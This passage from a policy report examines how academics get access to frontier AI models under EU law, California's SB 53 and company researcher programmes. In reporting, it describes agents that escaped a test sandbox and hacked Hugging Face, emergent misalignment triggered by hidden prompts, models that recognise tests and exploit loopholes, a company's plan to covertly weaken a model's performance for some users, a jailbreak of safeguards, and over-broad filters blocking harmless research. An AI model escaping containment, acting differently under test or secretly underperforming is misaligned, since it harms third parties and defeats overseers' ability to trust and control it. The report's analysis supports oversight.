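Under Article 92, only the Commission can open an evaluation, and it chooses whom to appoint. Academics on the panel can start the process with an alert, but they first need grounds for suspicion, which they would have to get from public models, published research or ordinary use. Emergent misalignment would have been hard to find this way, since nobody had predicted it. After Betley's team published the finding, a panel could have cited it in an alert and asked for someone to check a closed model for the same effect.

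The independence rule may also exclude people with the most relevant experience. A professor who works part-time for a developer would plainly have a conflict of interest. It's less clear how the Commission would treat someone who had accepted free computing credits, as Betley's team did from OpenAI.

The Code offers a second route, through the companies. After release, signatories must give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, to the models' reasoning where it exists, and to the versions with the fewest safeguards. With those versions, a university team would no longer have to guess what behavior the other safeguards block. The companies may not train on the evaluators' work without permission. They also may not punish evaluators for publishing, as long as the evaluators follow rules on matters such as user data and advance notice to the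 company.

University researchers should easily meet the Code's expectation of expertise in testing teams, since a relevant PhD or peer-reviewed publications count towards it. But the company publishes the selection criteria and picks the evaluators, and no applicant is entitled to a place. The access is for monitoring systemic risks, and the passage on testing after release doesn't mention fine-tuning, so a team that wanted to repeat the emergent misalignment experiment on a closed model couldn't count on getting permission. A developer can also avoid the duty to give access for a given risk by showing that its model is similarly safe to an earlier one.

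The Commission's power to demand access to a model took effect only in August 2026, and no use of it appears to be public yet. The power may have an effect even if it isn't used, because a company that expects a formal demand has a reason to cooperate earlier. But developers and the Commission haven't yet had to settle in public whether "further appropriate technical means" includes access to activations and weights, or whether an API with the filters turned off would be enough.

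## Two expert reports that worked from public evidence

The EU Code's drafters could question developers at private workshops. Two other groups led by academics had no frontier model of their own and worked mainly from published research. One summarised the science of AI risk for governments, and the other advised California, which passed a law based partly on that advice.

### A report without recommendations

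Governments meeting at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023 asked for a shared scientific account of what advanced AI can do and what risks it poses. The second edition of that account, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), came out in February 2026. It concentrates on risks that arise in the most capable models, about which outsiders know least, while the first edition, a year earlier, also covered subjects such as bias, privacy and copyright.

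Yoshua Bengio, who also chaired one of the EU Code's working groups, led the writing and has final responsibility for the text. Of the 34 people named as chair or writers, 15 list a university as their affiliation. Most of the others list think tanks, nonprofits or public research institutes, and none lists a frontier developer. Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, Bengio's institute in Quebec, provided the secretariat.

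Outside specialists read the early drafts. A combined draft then went to senior advisers, about 30 civil society groups and a panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. The report lists China among those countries but not the United States, where most frontier developers are based. Eighteen companies and other industry organisations also reviewed the draft, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The writers decided which comments to accept. Company reviewers could correct mistakes that nobody else would have noticed, but reviewing a draft doesn't oblige a company to share its test results.

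The report makes no policy recommendations. Bengio and colleagues instead describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may lock in rules that don't work, while governments that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Leaving the choice to governments probably made it easier for nominees of such different countries to advise on one document. It also means that the academics didn't write a rule, and ministers can cite the report as easily to justify waiting as to justify acting.

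### How much comes from the developers

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that some of the evidence is limited. For example, people have documented many cases of AI-assisted scams, blackmail and fake intimate images, but there is little systematic data on how common or severe these harms are. Testing before release has also become less reliable, because models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Developers face this problem too, and having the weights doesn't automatically solve it.

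The finding on cyberattacks relies heavily on evidence from AI developers. Bengio and colleagues report growing evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in real attacks, and the evidence they name in their summary is "security analyses by AI companies". Developers have this evidence because they can look up an attacker's account and read the conversation, while a victim may find traces of the intruder but usually can't tell which model helped write the code.

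This is decent evidence that such attacks happen, since a company gains little by inventing abuse of its own product. But it is poor evidence of how often they happen, because each company chooses which cases to publish and outsiders can't count the ones it missed or withheld. More computing power or access to the weights wouldn't help outsiders, because even a complete copy of a model doesn't include a record of who has misused it.

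The report's finding on biological weapons also starts with the companies, several of which added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their own tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. How worrying that is depends partly on how good the tests were. But outsiders can study both this risk and persuasion through human trials, although they sometimes need the companies' help. Academics therefore depend on the companies most for evidence of what people are already doing with the models.

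### Why California asked academics

In 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, sponsored SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety and testing duties on developers of large models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September and set up a working group instead, as the law firm Jenner & Block recounts in *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). He wanted the group to study how to govern AI and recommend an approach.

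He chose three people to lead it: Fei-Fei Li, co-director of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI; Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. They released a draft in March 2025 and the final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), in June. Most of the draft's 24 named reviewers were professors, and none was listed with a company affiliation. The leaders then sought comments from other sectors.

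In medicine, policymakers can often insist on randomised trials. Bommasani and colleagues thought the science of testing AI was too immature for that, so their evidence also included simulations, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and history.

They took their historical cases from the internet, consumer products and energy. The internet shows that early design decisions can persist for decades, which is an argument for thinking about safety from the start. In their view, consumer products and energy show that rules can draw on an industry's expertise as long as somebody independent verifies its claims, an approach they call "trust but verify".

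Academics can study such historical cases without access to a model, because the cases are about regulating companies that know more than their regulators. But the cases can't show how dangerous a model is, and choosing different ones might have led to different advice. The recombinant DNA guidelines, for instance, started strict and became looser.

These three documents share some contributors. Rishi Bommasani and Scott Singer, the lead writers in California, later contributed to the international report. Bengio reviewed the California draft, and Anka Reuel, a vice-chair for the EU Code, helped write that draft. Because of this overlap, agreement among the documents is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate groups would be.

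### What became of the recommendations

The working group didn't endorse any bill. Three weeks after its final report, Wiener rewrote another of his bills, SB 53, as a transparency law for the largest AI companies. According to a press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, the new provisions drew on the group's recommendations. An analysis by the California Legislature lists three advocacy groups as the bill's sponsors, so the academics weren't its only source. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025.

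The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, credits the working group by name and repeats several of its principles almost word for word. The law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, ten times the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Its strictest requirements apply to "large" developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

| Subject | What the working group advised | What SB 53 requires | Result |
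|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing information | More openness about how companies acquire data, their safety and security practices, tests before release and effects after it | Large developers publish a safety framework and follow it, and they summarise their risk assessments when they release a model | Mostly adopted, but without disclosure of how companies acquire data |
| Outside research | Evaluations by third parties, with a "safe harbour" that protects evaluators from legal trouble | Large developers describe how they use outside evaluators and how far these were involved | Reduced to disclosure, with no safe harbour |
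| Whistleblowers | Clear protections | Developers may not punish staff responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents for reporting serious dangers or violations; large developers provide an anonymous internal channel | Adopted for a narrow group |
| Incidents | A system for reporting harm after release | Developers report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Adopted with a high threshold |
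| Who is covered | Thresholds that officials can adapt over time | From 2027, a state department recommends updates to the definitions each year | Adopted, but only as advice to the legislature |

The change concerning outside research matters most for academics. The working group's sixth principle lists whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information as the key instruments for transparency. Legislators copied that sentence into the law's preamble but left out third-party evaluations. A developer that used no outside evaluators could apparently comply by disclosing that. SB 53 does not protect a university team that tests a model in violation of the company's terms of use.

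Another California law narrows the gap on data, since it has required developers to publish information about their training data since January 2026. The limit on whistleblowers is more serious. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for protection. An engineer who trains models but isn't responsible for managing critical risks doesn't qualify. Older state law still protects that engineer for reporting a violation of the law, but may not for reporting a danger that involves no violation.

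Lobbying led to some of the changes. According to Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, the technology industry got the bill weakened, and legislators gave up safety and liability provisions. The academics had contributed principles and some of the law's wording, but they had no vote on what stayed in.

Academics also won't see most of what SB 53 makes companies report to state officials. Incident reports and companies' summaries of risk from models they use internally are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027 the state will publish an anonymised annual summary of the incidents.

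### Rules that rest on ignorance

The California case suggests an answer to the argument from access. To justify a rule that models must not give a certain kind of help, somebody has to show that models can give it and that developers can prevent it. Supporters of a rule that companies must publish what they tested and found have to show instead that the models might do serious harm, that the companies have relevant information the people at risk lack, and that the benefits of disclosure outweigh its drawbacks.

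Arguing for a disclosure rule doesn't require access to model weights. Outsiders are best placed to show what outsiders can't find out, and Bommasani and colleagues were able to establish "systemic opacity in key areas" by looking at what companies publish. Academics' lack of access weakens their claims about what a model can do, but it is also part of the evidence for requiring disclosure. Bommasani and colleagues also recommend "evidence-generating policy", meaning early rules that produce the information needed to write better ones.

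Drafters can know that they lack information without knowing what to ask for, though. Nobody had predicted emergent misalignment, so a disclosure form written in 2024 wouldn't have included a question about it. A company also can't disclose what it never measured, and if it must publish its results, it may prefer not to run a test that could embarrass it. SB 53 partly guards against this by requiring large developers to describe how they assess catastrophic risks and then follow that description.

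As with the EU Code, outsiders cannot easily judge companies' claims about trade secrets. SB 53 lets companies redact trade secrets themselves, but they must explain the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the unredacted version for five years.

A more basic objection is that disclosure rules don't define what is safe. A company could publish a framework that allows a great deal of risk, follow it exactly and comply with SB 53. The legislature more or less admits this in the preamble, where it says that safety will depend in part on developers taking due care. Still, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation if a large developer breaks its own framework or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. Critics and other regulators can also read a lax framework.

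It's also doubtful that anyone could have written a good safety limit for AI in 2025, because developers were having trouble with their own tests and AI had no equivalent of counting surviving bacteria. This is a good reason to begin with disclosure, but not to stop there once the disclosures have produced better evidence.

Ignorance can also support much stricter rules. Berg and his colleagues called for their moratorium without knowing how dangerous spliced bacteria were. Choosing disclosure over a pause requires a further judgement about how bad the harm might be, whether people could reverse it and what they would lose by waiting. The California group made that judgement when it set out to balance AI's benefits against its "material risks". Academics can defend such a judgement in public, but they can't derive it from their lack of access.

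### A hack below the reporting threshold

The law's first big test came in July 2026, when OpenAI was evaluating two models as agents that could act on computers by themselves. The agents escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

OpenAI disclosed the hack even though SB 53 didn't require it to. State officials said the hack fell below the law's threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

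The law's definitions explain most of the result. Loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. An autonomous cyberattack counts if it does harm on the scale of a "catastrophic risk", meaning more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls counts if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and doesn't happen in a test designed to provoke it.

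The legislature set those thresholds, but Bommasani and colleagues had also focused on the effects of AI after release, which they recommended monitoring through incident reporting. The Hugging Face attack happened during testing. This may be a typical mistake for outsiders, who can see the harm a company's products do far more easily than a test going wrong. It wasn't only the academics' mistake, since OpenAI had opposed SB 53 altogether.

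In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, and to have developers monitor them for potential serious incidents. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, notes that it was the first major AI lab to call for changes. OpenAI proposed a narrow definition, covering conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. That would cover the kind of accident OpenAI had just had. It might not cover an agent that disabled the company's own monitoring, although OpenAI separately asked for stronger protection of internal controls.

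Wiener instead argued that Newsom should have signed SB 1047. He has an interest in defending his own bill. Still, a duty to take precautions applies before anything goes wrong, unlike a duty to report incidents.

### The suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the hack. News reports describe two claims, neither under SB 53. The clearest account is IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

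One claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled people about how safely it develops and tests models, and that it let agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. A claim about "unlawful" practices can rest on the breach of another statute, which could in principle be SB 53, but there is no mention in the reports of SB 53 being used this way.

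The other claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the potential harm outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. It is asking a judge to decide whether a developer's conduct was acceptably safe, the kind of decision that SB 53 avoids, under a law that isn't specific to AI.

Bonta wants the court to order changes at OpenAI, take away any profits from the alleged misconduct and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. That is far below SB 53's maximum of $1 million, but there may be many violations. CBS News, in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, quotes Bonta as calling the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". The number comes from OpenAI, which told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes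 UK notes that these aren't 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

No court has ruled on any of this. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has published detailed technical and independent reports on the hack, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

Even the state says it lacks information. Bonta writes in the complaint that OpenAI's lack of transparency and misrepresentations leave the true extent of its violations unknown. He also says the company answered his subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed his office several times.

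In *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026), Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor and a senior adviser on the California report, says the suit could help by leading a judge to order better monitoring of agents. He says it could also produce a fuller account of what happened through discovery, when each side has to hand over evidence. Myrow adds that court cases can provide this visibility only if the parties don't settle before trial.

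## Researcher access programmes

Academics who want more access to a closed model than paying customers get usually have to ask the company that made it. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over evidence, but few research projects can wait for one. OpenAI and Anthropic both run programmes for outside researchers. Google, Microsoft and Meta also fund outside researchers through fellowships, grants or university partnerships, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026).

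Four schemes have published terms that are easy to compare. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* describes free subscriptions for scientists. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* and Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026) describe API credits. The fourth is a fellowship that OpenAI (2026) announced in April.

| Scheme | Who can apply | What they get | How the company chooses | Purpose |
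|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT for Academic Researchers (terms from November 2026) | Faculty and postdocs who have published in the past three years in natural science, mathematics, engineering or computer science | Three ChatGPT Plus seats for up to 12 months | First come, first served among eligible applicants | General scientific use |
| OpenAI Researcher Access Program | People at universities or other research organisations, and nonprofits that do research | Up to $1,000 of API credits, valid for 12 months | Reviews every three months, for fit with OpenAI's priorities | Safety and social effects of AI |
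| Anthropic External Researcher Access Program | Researchers in AI safety and alignment | $1,000 of API credits, rarely more | Reviews every month; can refuse for any reason without explaining | Safety topics Anthropic considers a high priority |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Outside researchers, engineers and practitioners, with no set credentials | Stipend, mentor, computing and API credits from September 2026 to February 2027 | Judges research ability and asks for references | Safety research, without access to internal systems |

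### A free subscription

The subscription scheme is by far the largest of these programmes and offers the least access. OpenAI planned to admit 10,000 researchers in the summer of 2026 and 100,000 through 2027, for work such as protein modelling, literature reviews and grant applications, according to its *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*. By 10 August OpenAI had received more than 13,000 applications and decided to choose the first group by lottery. Each successful applicant could bring in four colleagues, who also counted towards the 10,000 places, so if they all did, only about 2,000 applicants were chosen.

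In November OpenAI raised the planned total to 200,000 people but made each grant smaller, according to OpenAI's *Broadening access to AI for scientists*. Each grant originally provided five seats with the usage limits of the Pro subscription, according to The New Indian Express's *OpenAI announces free ChatGPT access for academic researchers*. New grants provide three seats on the cheaper Plus subscription.

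A researcher with a seat can check how the product responds to an ordinary user, such as whether it refuses to answer a dangerous question. Measuring how often it refuses is much harder, because the July offer included no API credits, so someone would have to hold thousands of conversations by hand. The list of eligible fields also leaves out social science, which is needed for persuasion trials, and law, which is needed for writing rules.

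OpenAI may study how participants use ChatGPT, though it says it will publish only aggregate findings and won't train on their data by default. IBTimes UK's *Experts Warn OpenAI's Free AI for 100,000 Scientists* cites analysts who think the scheme is meant to tie scientists to one company's tools. The article doesn't name them, so it is weak evidence about OpenAI's motives. Whatever OpenAI intended, a laboratory that has built its methods around a free product has a reason to stay on good terms with the supplier.

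### API credits

Researchers with API credits can use a program to question a released model. This lets them measure how often the model refuses, invents facts or changes people's minds, and check some of the figures its developer has published. They cannot separate the effect of the model's training from that of its filters with API credits alone.

Neither credit scheme exempts researchers from the usage rules. OpenAI invites research on misuse and resistance to attack, but a researcher suspended because their tests look like an attack has to appeal through the help centre. Anthropic directs people who study jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) to a programme that pays for reports of faults. It can make exceptions to its rules for people who already work closely with one of its employees, but this favours researchers the company knows and trusts, who may not be its sharpest critics.

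OpenAI's list of topics includes how models work internally, but its credits don't give researchers access to the internals of its own closed models. Credits also can't keep a model available. OpenAI will shut down GPT-5, one of the models that novices used in the biology trial, on 11 December 2026. It may sell a customer dedicated capacity to keep using an old model, and Anthropic grants access to certain retired models in special cases at the normal price. Without one of these arrangements, nobody can check an earlier finding on a retired model.

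### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning lets an outsider check whether a model's good behaviour survives a little more training. Betley's team found emergent misalignment this way, using an OpenAI service that the company is now phasing out. On 14 January 2027, OpenAI will also shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and customers' fine-tuned versions of them, so the team will lose its altered models unless OpenAI makes an exception.

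Anthropic doesn't offer fine-tuning through its own API. Its help page from March 2026 mentions only a preview through Amazon's cloud service, which the research credits don't cover.

Closing the service stops customers from using it to make a misaligned model. But outsiders now have no ordinary way to find out how the model would behave if a thief took the weights and trained them further. Even while the service was open, they couldn't use it to learn why training had changed a model.

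### Versions with fewer safeguards

Companies also let some users past their filters. Anthropic vets these users by hand, checking whether their organisation is legitimate, whether it follows Anthropic's policies and how well it protects information. Members of its programme for security work must let Anthropic retain their data, with some exceptions, and by default may use the programme only for internal purposes, such as securing their own organisation's code. Another programme, for biologists, gives access to the advanced biology abilities of Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic set it up with the US government and said it expected to open enrolment for scientists soon.

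These programmes are mainly for people who want to use the model's abilities in their own work. A safety researcher who was admitted, and whose terms allowed testing, could compare the model with and without its filters to measure how much protection the filters add. The researcher still could not study how a helpful-only version behaves.

Researchers without such permission run into safeguards that are often too broad. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic reduced the number of biology requests the model blocked by about 85%, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. Anthropic did this to reduce false positives, so it presumably thinks most of the earlier blocks stopped harmless work. For Fable 5.1, it reported 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity. Both figures come from the company, and outsiders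 can't check them without knowing what it counted as harmless.

In online discussions that summer, some independent safety researchers said the filters had interfered with studies of how to control AI systems and with questions about training small models. Another, who also worked on small models, reported no trouble. These reports are anecdotal, but an unpredictable filter is a problem for an experiment even if it rarely blocks answers, because the blocked answers are unlikely to be a random sample.

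### Early access

Every scheme in the table that gives access to a model covers released models. Anthropic reserves unreleased models for "a very limited number" of testing partners that it chooses. Early access lets outsiders check a developer's safety claims before the public relies on them, while the developer can still act on the findings.

Some testers told Axios in July 2026 that they had far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). The EU Code gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most tests. Researchers often had to share one API connection with a usage cap, which they reached too quickly to run large tests before release. A short test on a capped connection can still reveal a dangerous capability, but finding none is much weaker evidence that the model is safe in that respect.

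Good tests have also become expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder cybersecurity test based on serious, unpublished software flaws, which his team would have to buy for $50,000 to $100,000 each. A $1,000 credit is small by comparison. Canal has a commercial interest because his company sells tests, but the price of such flaws is a problem for anyone who wants to build this kind of test.

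Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluation group Apollo Research, argues that testing before release may come too late, because a misaligned model could already do harm during training or internal tests. He had a recent example in the Hugging Face hack. A researcher who gets access to a model a week before launch can't check whether it was safe to train.

### Why questions and answers aren't enough

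*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) made the first full case against auditing models by their outputs alone. A tester with black-box access can try only the questions somebody thinks of, and these may all miss a rare failure. With the model's gradients, the tester can search systematically for inputs that make it fail. Activations may show what the model is representing, and fine-tuning can bring out abilities it doesn't normally display.

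The paper also asks for "outside-the-box" access, meaning access to the developer's documents, code, training data and test results. An auditor who knows how a company trained a model has a better idea of where to look for faults.

Later findings mostly support the argument. One of the emergent misalignment models showed its misalignment only when the prompt contained a trigger, which a tester could easily never type. OpenAI's early warning sign in GPT-4o appeared only in the model's activations.

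However, Betley's team found the original problem without seeing any activations. Casper and colleagues' title is right about audits meant to show that a model is safe, but black-box work is still useful because a single bad answer can refute a claim that a model never gives one.

No scheme in the table gives outsiders the activations or weights of a closed model. Casper and colleagues suggest ways to provide this access without letting the weights out, including tools that run on the company's servers, secure rooms on its premises and contracts. Until companies offer such access, outsiders can't check claims about why a closed model behaves as it does.

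### Refusing, withdrawing and steering access

Outsiders who rely on a company for access can lose it for reasons that have nothing to do with their research. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, according to ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules*. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations after government approval on 26 June, and Fable 5 came back around the start of July.

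The government's concern followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. Anthropic then trained a filter that it says blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. The research led to a repair, as testing should, but it also helped cause a shutdown that lasted weeks, which may make some researchers hesitate to report the next fault.

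Steering is harder to notice than a shutdown. Anthropic had planned to make Fable 5 less effective, without telling users, when they asked for help developing frontier language models. It kept the limits but, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*, dropped the secrecy in June after a backlash and told Wired that it had made "the wrong tradeoff".

Anthropic had mentioned the plan in Fable 5's system card, a long document about the model's abilities and risks, though Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, describes it as tucked away there. A researcher who measured how well Fable 5 could do AI research, one of the abilities that safety researchers most want to track, might have recorded a low score without knowing that the company had lowered it. If the limits are visible, the researcher at least knows to discard the result.

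Depending on a company for access can affect what testers say, even if the company never threatens anyone. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies give access to private models voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side". He thinks this is why testing periods are short and connections are limited. Outsiders who are free to complain about these limits may still stay quiet to keep their access.

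### The companies' reasons

Companies restrict access partly to prevent misuse. OpenAI and Anthropic say that keeping weights closed helps, and in one respect it clearly does, because they can't take back a copy that someone has downloaded. An attacker could also pose as a researcher to get an unfiltered model and misuse it. These are good reasons to vet applicants and keep records of what they do. They don't explain why Anthropic can reject a safety project without giving a reason even if the project uses only its ordinary public models, though the volume of applications may explain this.

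Another reason is trade secrets. In *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Reuters cites sources who said that companies feared outside reviewers' findings could reveal valuable information, and that the same information can matter for judging a model's risks. This reason is more convincing for activations and training methods than for a version of the model with its filters off, which reveals little about how the company built it.

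Computing and staff time are scarce too. Anthropic says it sometimes gets thousands of applications in a week and can't answer them all. But scarcity doesn't explain how OpenAI divides what it gives away. IBTimes UK puts the price of the subscription in the July scheme at $200 a month, or $2,400 a year per person, which is more than twice the largest credit OpenAI gives to a safety researcher. The comparison is rough because the list price isn't what a subscription costs OpenAI, but it suggests that OpenAI gave more to help scientists use its product than to support safety researchers.

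### Published access policies

One proposed remedy is to require companies to state in advance who can get which forms of access to their models. Kembery and Reed (2024) call this a responsible access policy in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*. The company would first test what a model can do under each form of access, such as chat, fine-tuning and downloadable weights. It would then assess what different groups might do with that access, given their aims, skill, time and money. Finally, it would commit to conditions for granting and revoking access.

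An "access assessment matrix" would show the results for each form of access and each group of users. For example, a government institute might get the model's weights, while vetted researchers could fine-tune it through an API and the public could only chat with it. When the evidence was unclear, a company could trial the access temporarily over a closely monitored connection.

Such a policy would have helped academics who relied on OpenAI's fine-tuning. OpenAI gave them notice of the closure but no reason, and its page on the closure makes no separate provision for research. With a published policy, they could at least have checked the decision against criteria set in advance.

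The company would still set the policy and could rewrite it. Kembery and Reed admit that a badly applied policy might weaken support for legislation without improving how access is governed. Filling in the matrix could also take a lot of work, since each new model might change the risk in every cell. They presented the idea at a workshop and didn't test it with a developer.

### Legal protection and equal access

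Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) proposed two protections in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. The legal one is a promise by companies not to sue people who study their models in good faith and report faults responsibly. The technical one would protect these researchers' accounts from suspension, for instance by letting universities or other independent bodies vet them. Longpre and colleagues argue that companies' own access programmes can't replace these protections, because the programmes are poorly funded, represent too few people and aren't independent of the company's interests.

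A safe harbour would protect API researchers from losing their accounts for doing their work well. It would take little computing and wouldn't require companies to reveal secrets. The main difficulty is that before an account is restored, someone must decide whether its user was acting in good faith or using research as a cover. A safe harbour also wouldn't give researchers any new form of access, so they still couldn't test claims that depend on unreleased models or activations. California's working group recommended such protection, but the legislature left it out of SB 53.

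A more ambitious idea among independent safety researchers is access parity. Outsiders who work on safety would get the same models as an AI company's own staff, at about the same time and with the same limits. If AI does a growing share of research, outsiders with an older or more restricted model will fall further behind, even if they are equally skilled.

Parity of that kind mostly concerns using a model as an assistant. People who study models need fine-tuning and access to activations more than faster coding help, and ordinary employees may not have that access either. Parity would also give many more people sensitive access, and the June order shows that a government can forbid a company to provide it. Embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer, have come closest to parity so far. Anthropic has given METR roughly employee-level access, while OpenAI's pilot looks narrower than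 the "employee level" access it promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

### A legal right to platform data

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, a 2022 EU law on online services, gives vetted researchers a right to internal data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Academics who study social media there therefore don't have to rely on a company's goodwill. Their research must help people understand systemic risks, such as threats to elections or children, or judge what the platform does about them.

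Researchers apply to a national regulator, and the regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base decides. For many of the largest platforms, that country is Ireland. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, say who funds the work and show that they can keep the data secure. They must also explain why they need this particular data and publish their results free of charge.

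If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform then has 15 days to ask for a change, and only on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that sharing it would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It also has to suggest an alternative. The platform can raise some of the same objections as an AI developer, but the regulator, not the platform, decides whether to accept them.

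The right has been slow to produce results. Researchers could not apply for internal data until 29 October 2025 because the Commission first had to write detailed rules. A separate part of the article, on public data, came into use earlier, and the clearest results so far are findings that platforms obstructed it. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made access to public data too burdensome. That December it fined X €120 million, partly for hindering researchers and partly for misleading account badges and a poor advertising archive. A legal right evidently doesn't make companies cooperate, but it gives researchers who meet resistance a regulator to complain to.

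A similar right for AI models would go further than Article 92 of the AI Act, under which only the Commission can open an evaluation. An academic could start the process, and a regulator would weigh the company's claims about misuse and secrecy. The right would suit requests for specific records better than open-ended experiments. A researcher who wanted a developer's records of misuse, which Bengio's group could see only in the form the companies chose to publish, could explain quite precisely why they were needed. To allow for unexpected discoveries like emergent misalignment, the law would have to let researchers experiment without saying in advance what they expected to find. A regulator would have trouble judging whether such a request was proportionate.

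## Public computers and open-weight models

Academics wouldn't have to ask a company for access if they could train a frontier model themselves or get one nearly as good from someone else. Governments and a nonprofit have built computers for researchers to share, and several companies, most of the leading ones Chinese, let anyone download their models' weights. The shared computers are far too small to train a frontier model in a reasonable time, but researchers can use them to run and inspect very large models whose weights are available.

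### Who gets time on a shared computer

The main American scheme, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), matches researchers with computing time, data and models from federal agencies and companies. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) launched it as a pilot in January 2024. Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft are among its partners, according to GovExec (2026), so its users aren't fully independent of AI developers. NSF counts over 800 research projects so far. Most of the examples in NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*, such as identifying crop pests and planning radiotherapy, have little to do with safety. One safety project, by a team at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette, studied how attackers could make AI coding assistants slip malicious code into work that looks normal.

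The NAIRR pilot was due to end in January 2026, but NSF is turning it into a lasting programme. The San Diego Supercomputer Center will receive $35 million over five years to run it, as Bruch (2026) reports in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*. The money covers a website, training and coordination, but not a new supercomputer. A group of senators reintroduced a bill in 2026 to establish NAIRR in law, according to MeriTalk.

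Britain has one large machine, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, with 5,448 of Nvidia's GH200 chips. It opened to academia and industry in July 2025 and later to start-ups, according to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer*. In one 2026 call, each project could request 50,000 to 1.4 million GPU hours (a GPU hour is one chip running for an hour), but the call offered no money for staff. The priorities listed in ELIXIR-UK's *Access compute resource for AI x engineering biology research* include medical research, nuclear fusion and quantum technologies, but not AI safety by name.

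Applicants to this call review one another's proposals, according to UKRI, the British research funder. A safety researcher must therefore convince other users of the machine that the project is worthwhile, but doesn't need a developer's approval. UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* describes a simpler route, which offers up to 10,000 GPU hours within three months. That equals four or five GPUs running day and night, which would roughly double what a typical academic in Khandelwal's survey had.

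The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), at Northeastern University in Boston, lets researchers look inside open-weight models. They write an experiment on a laptop and send it to a shared copy of a model, where they can read and change the activations at every step. NCSA's *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI* puts NDIF's NSF award at $9 million. The service is running and is free for educational and research users who have an American affiliation or collaborator, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*. It is small. In June 2026, NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* listed eight H200s, a fairly recent Nvidia chip, and 24 older A40s. The largest model it advertised was DeepSeek R1, first released in January 2025.

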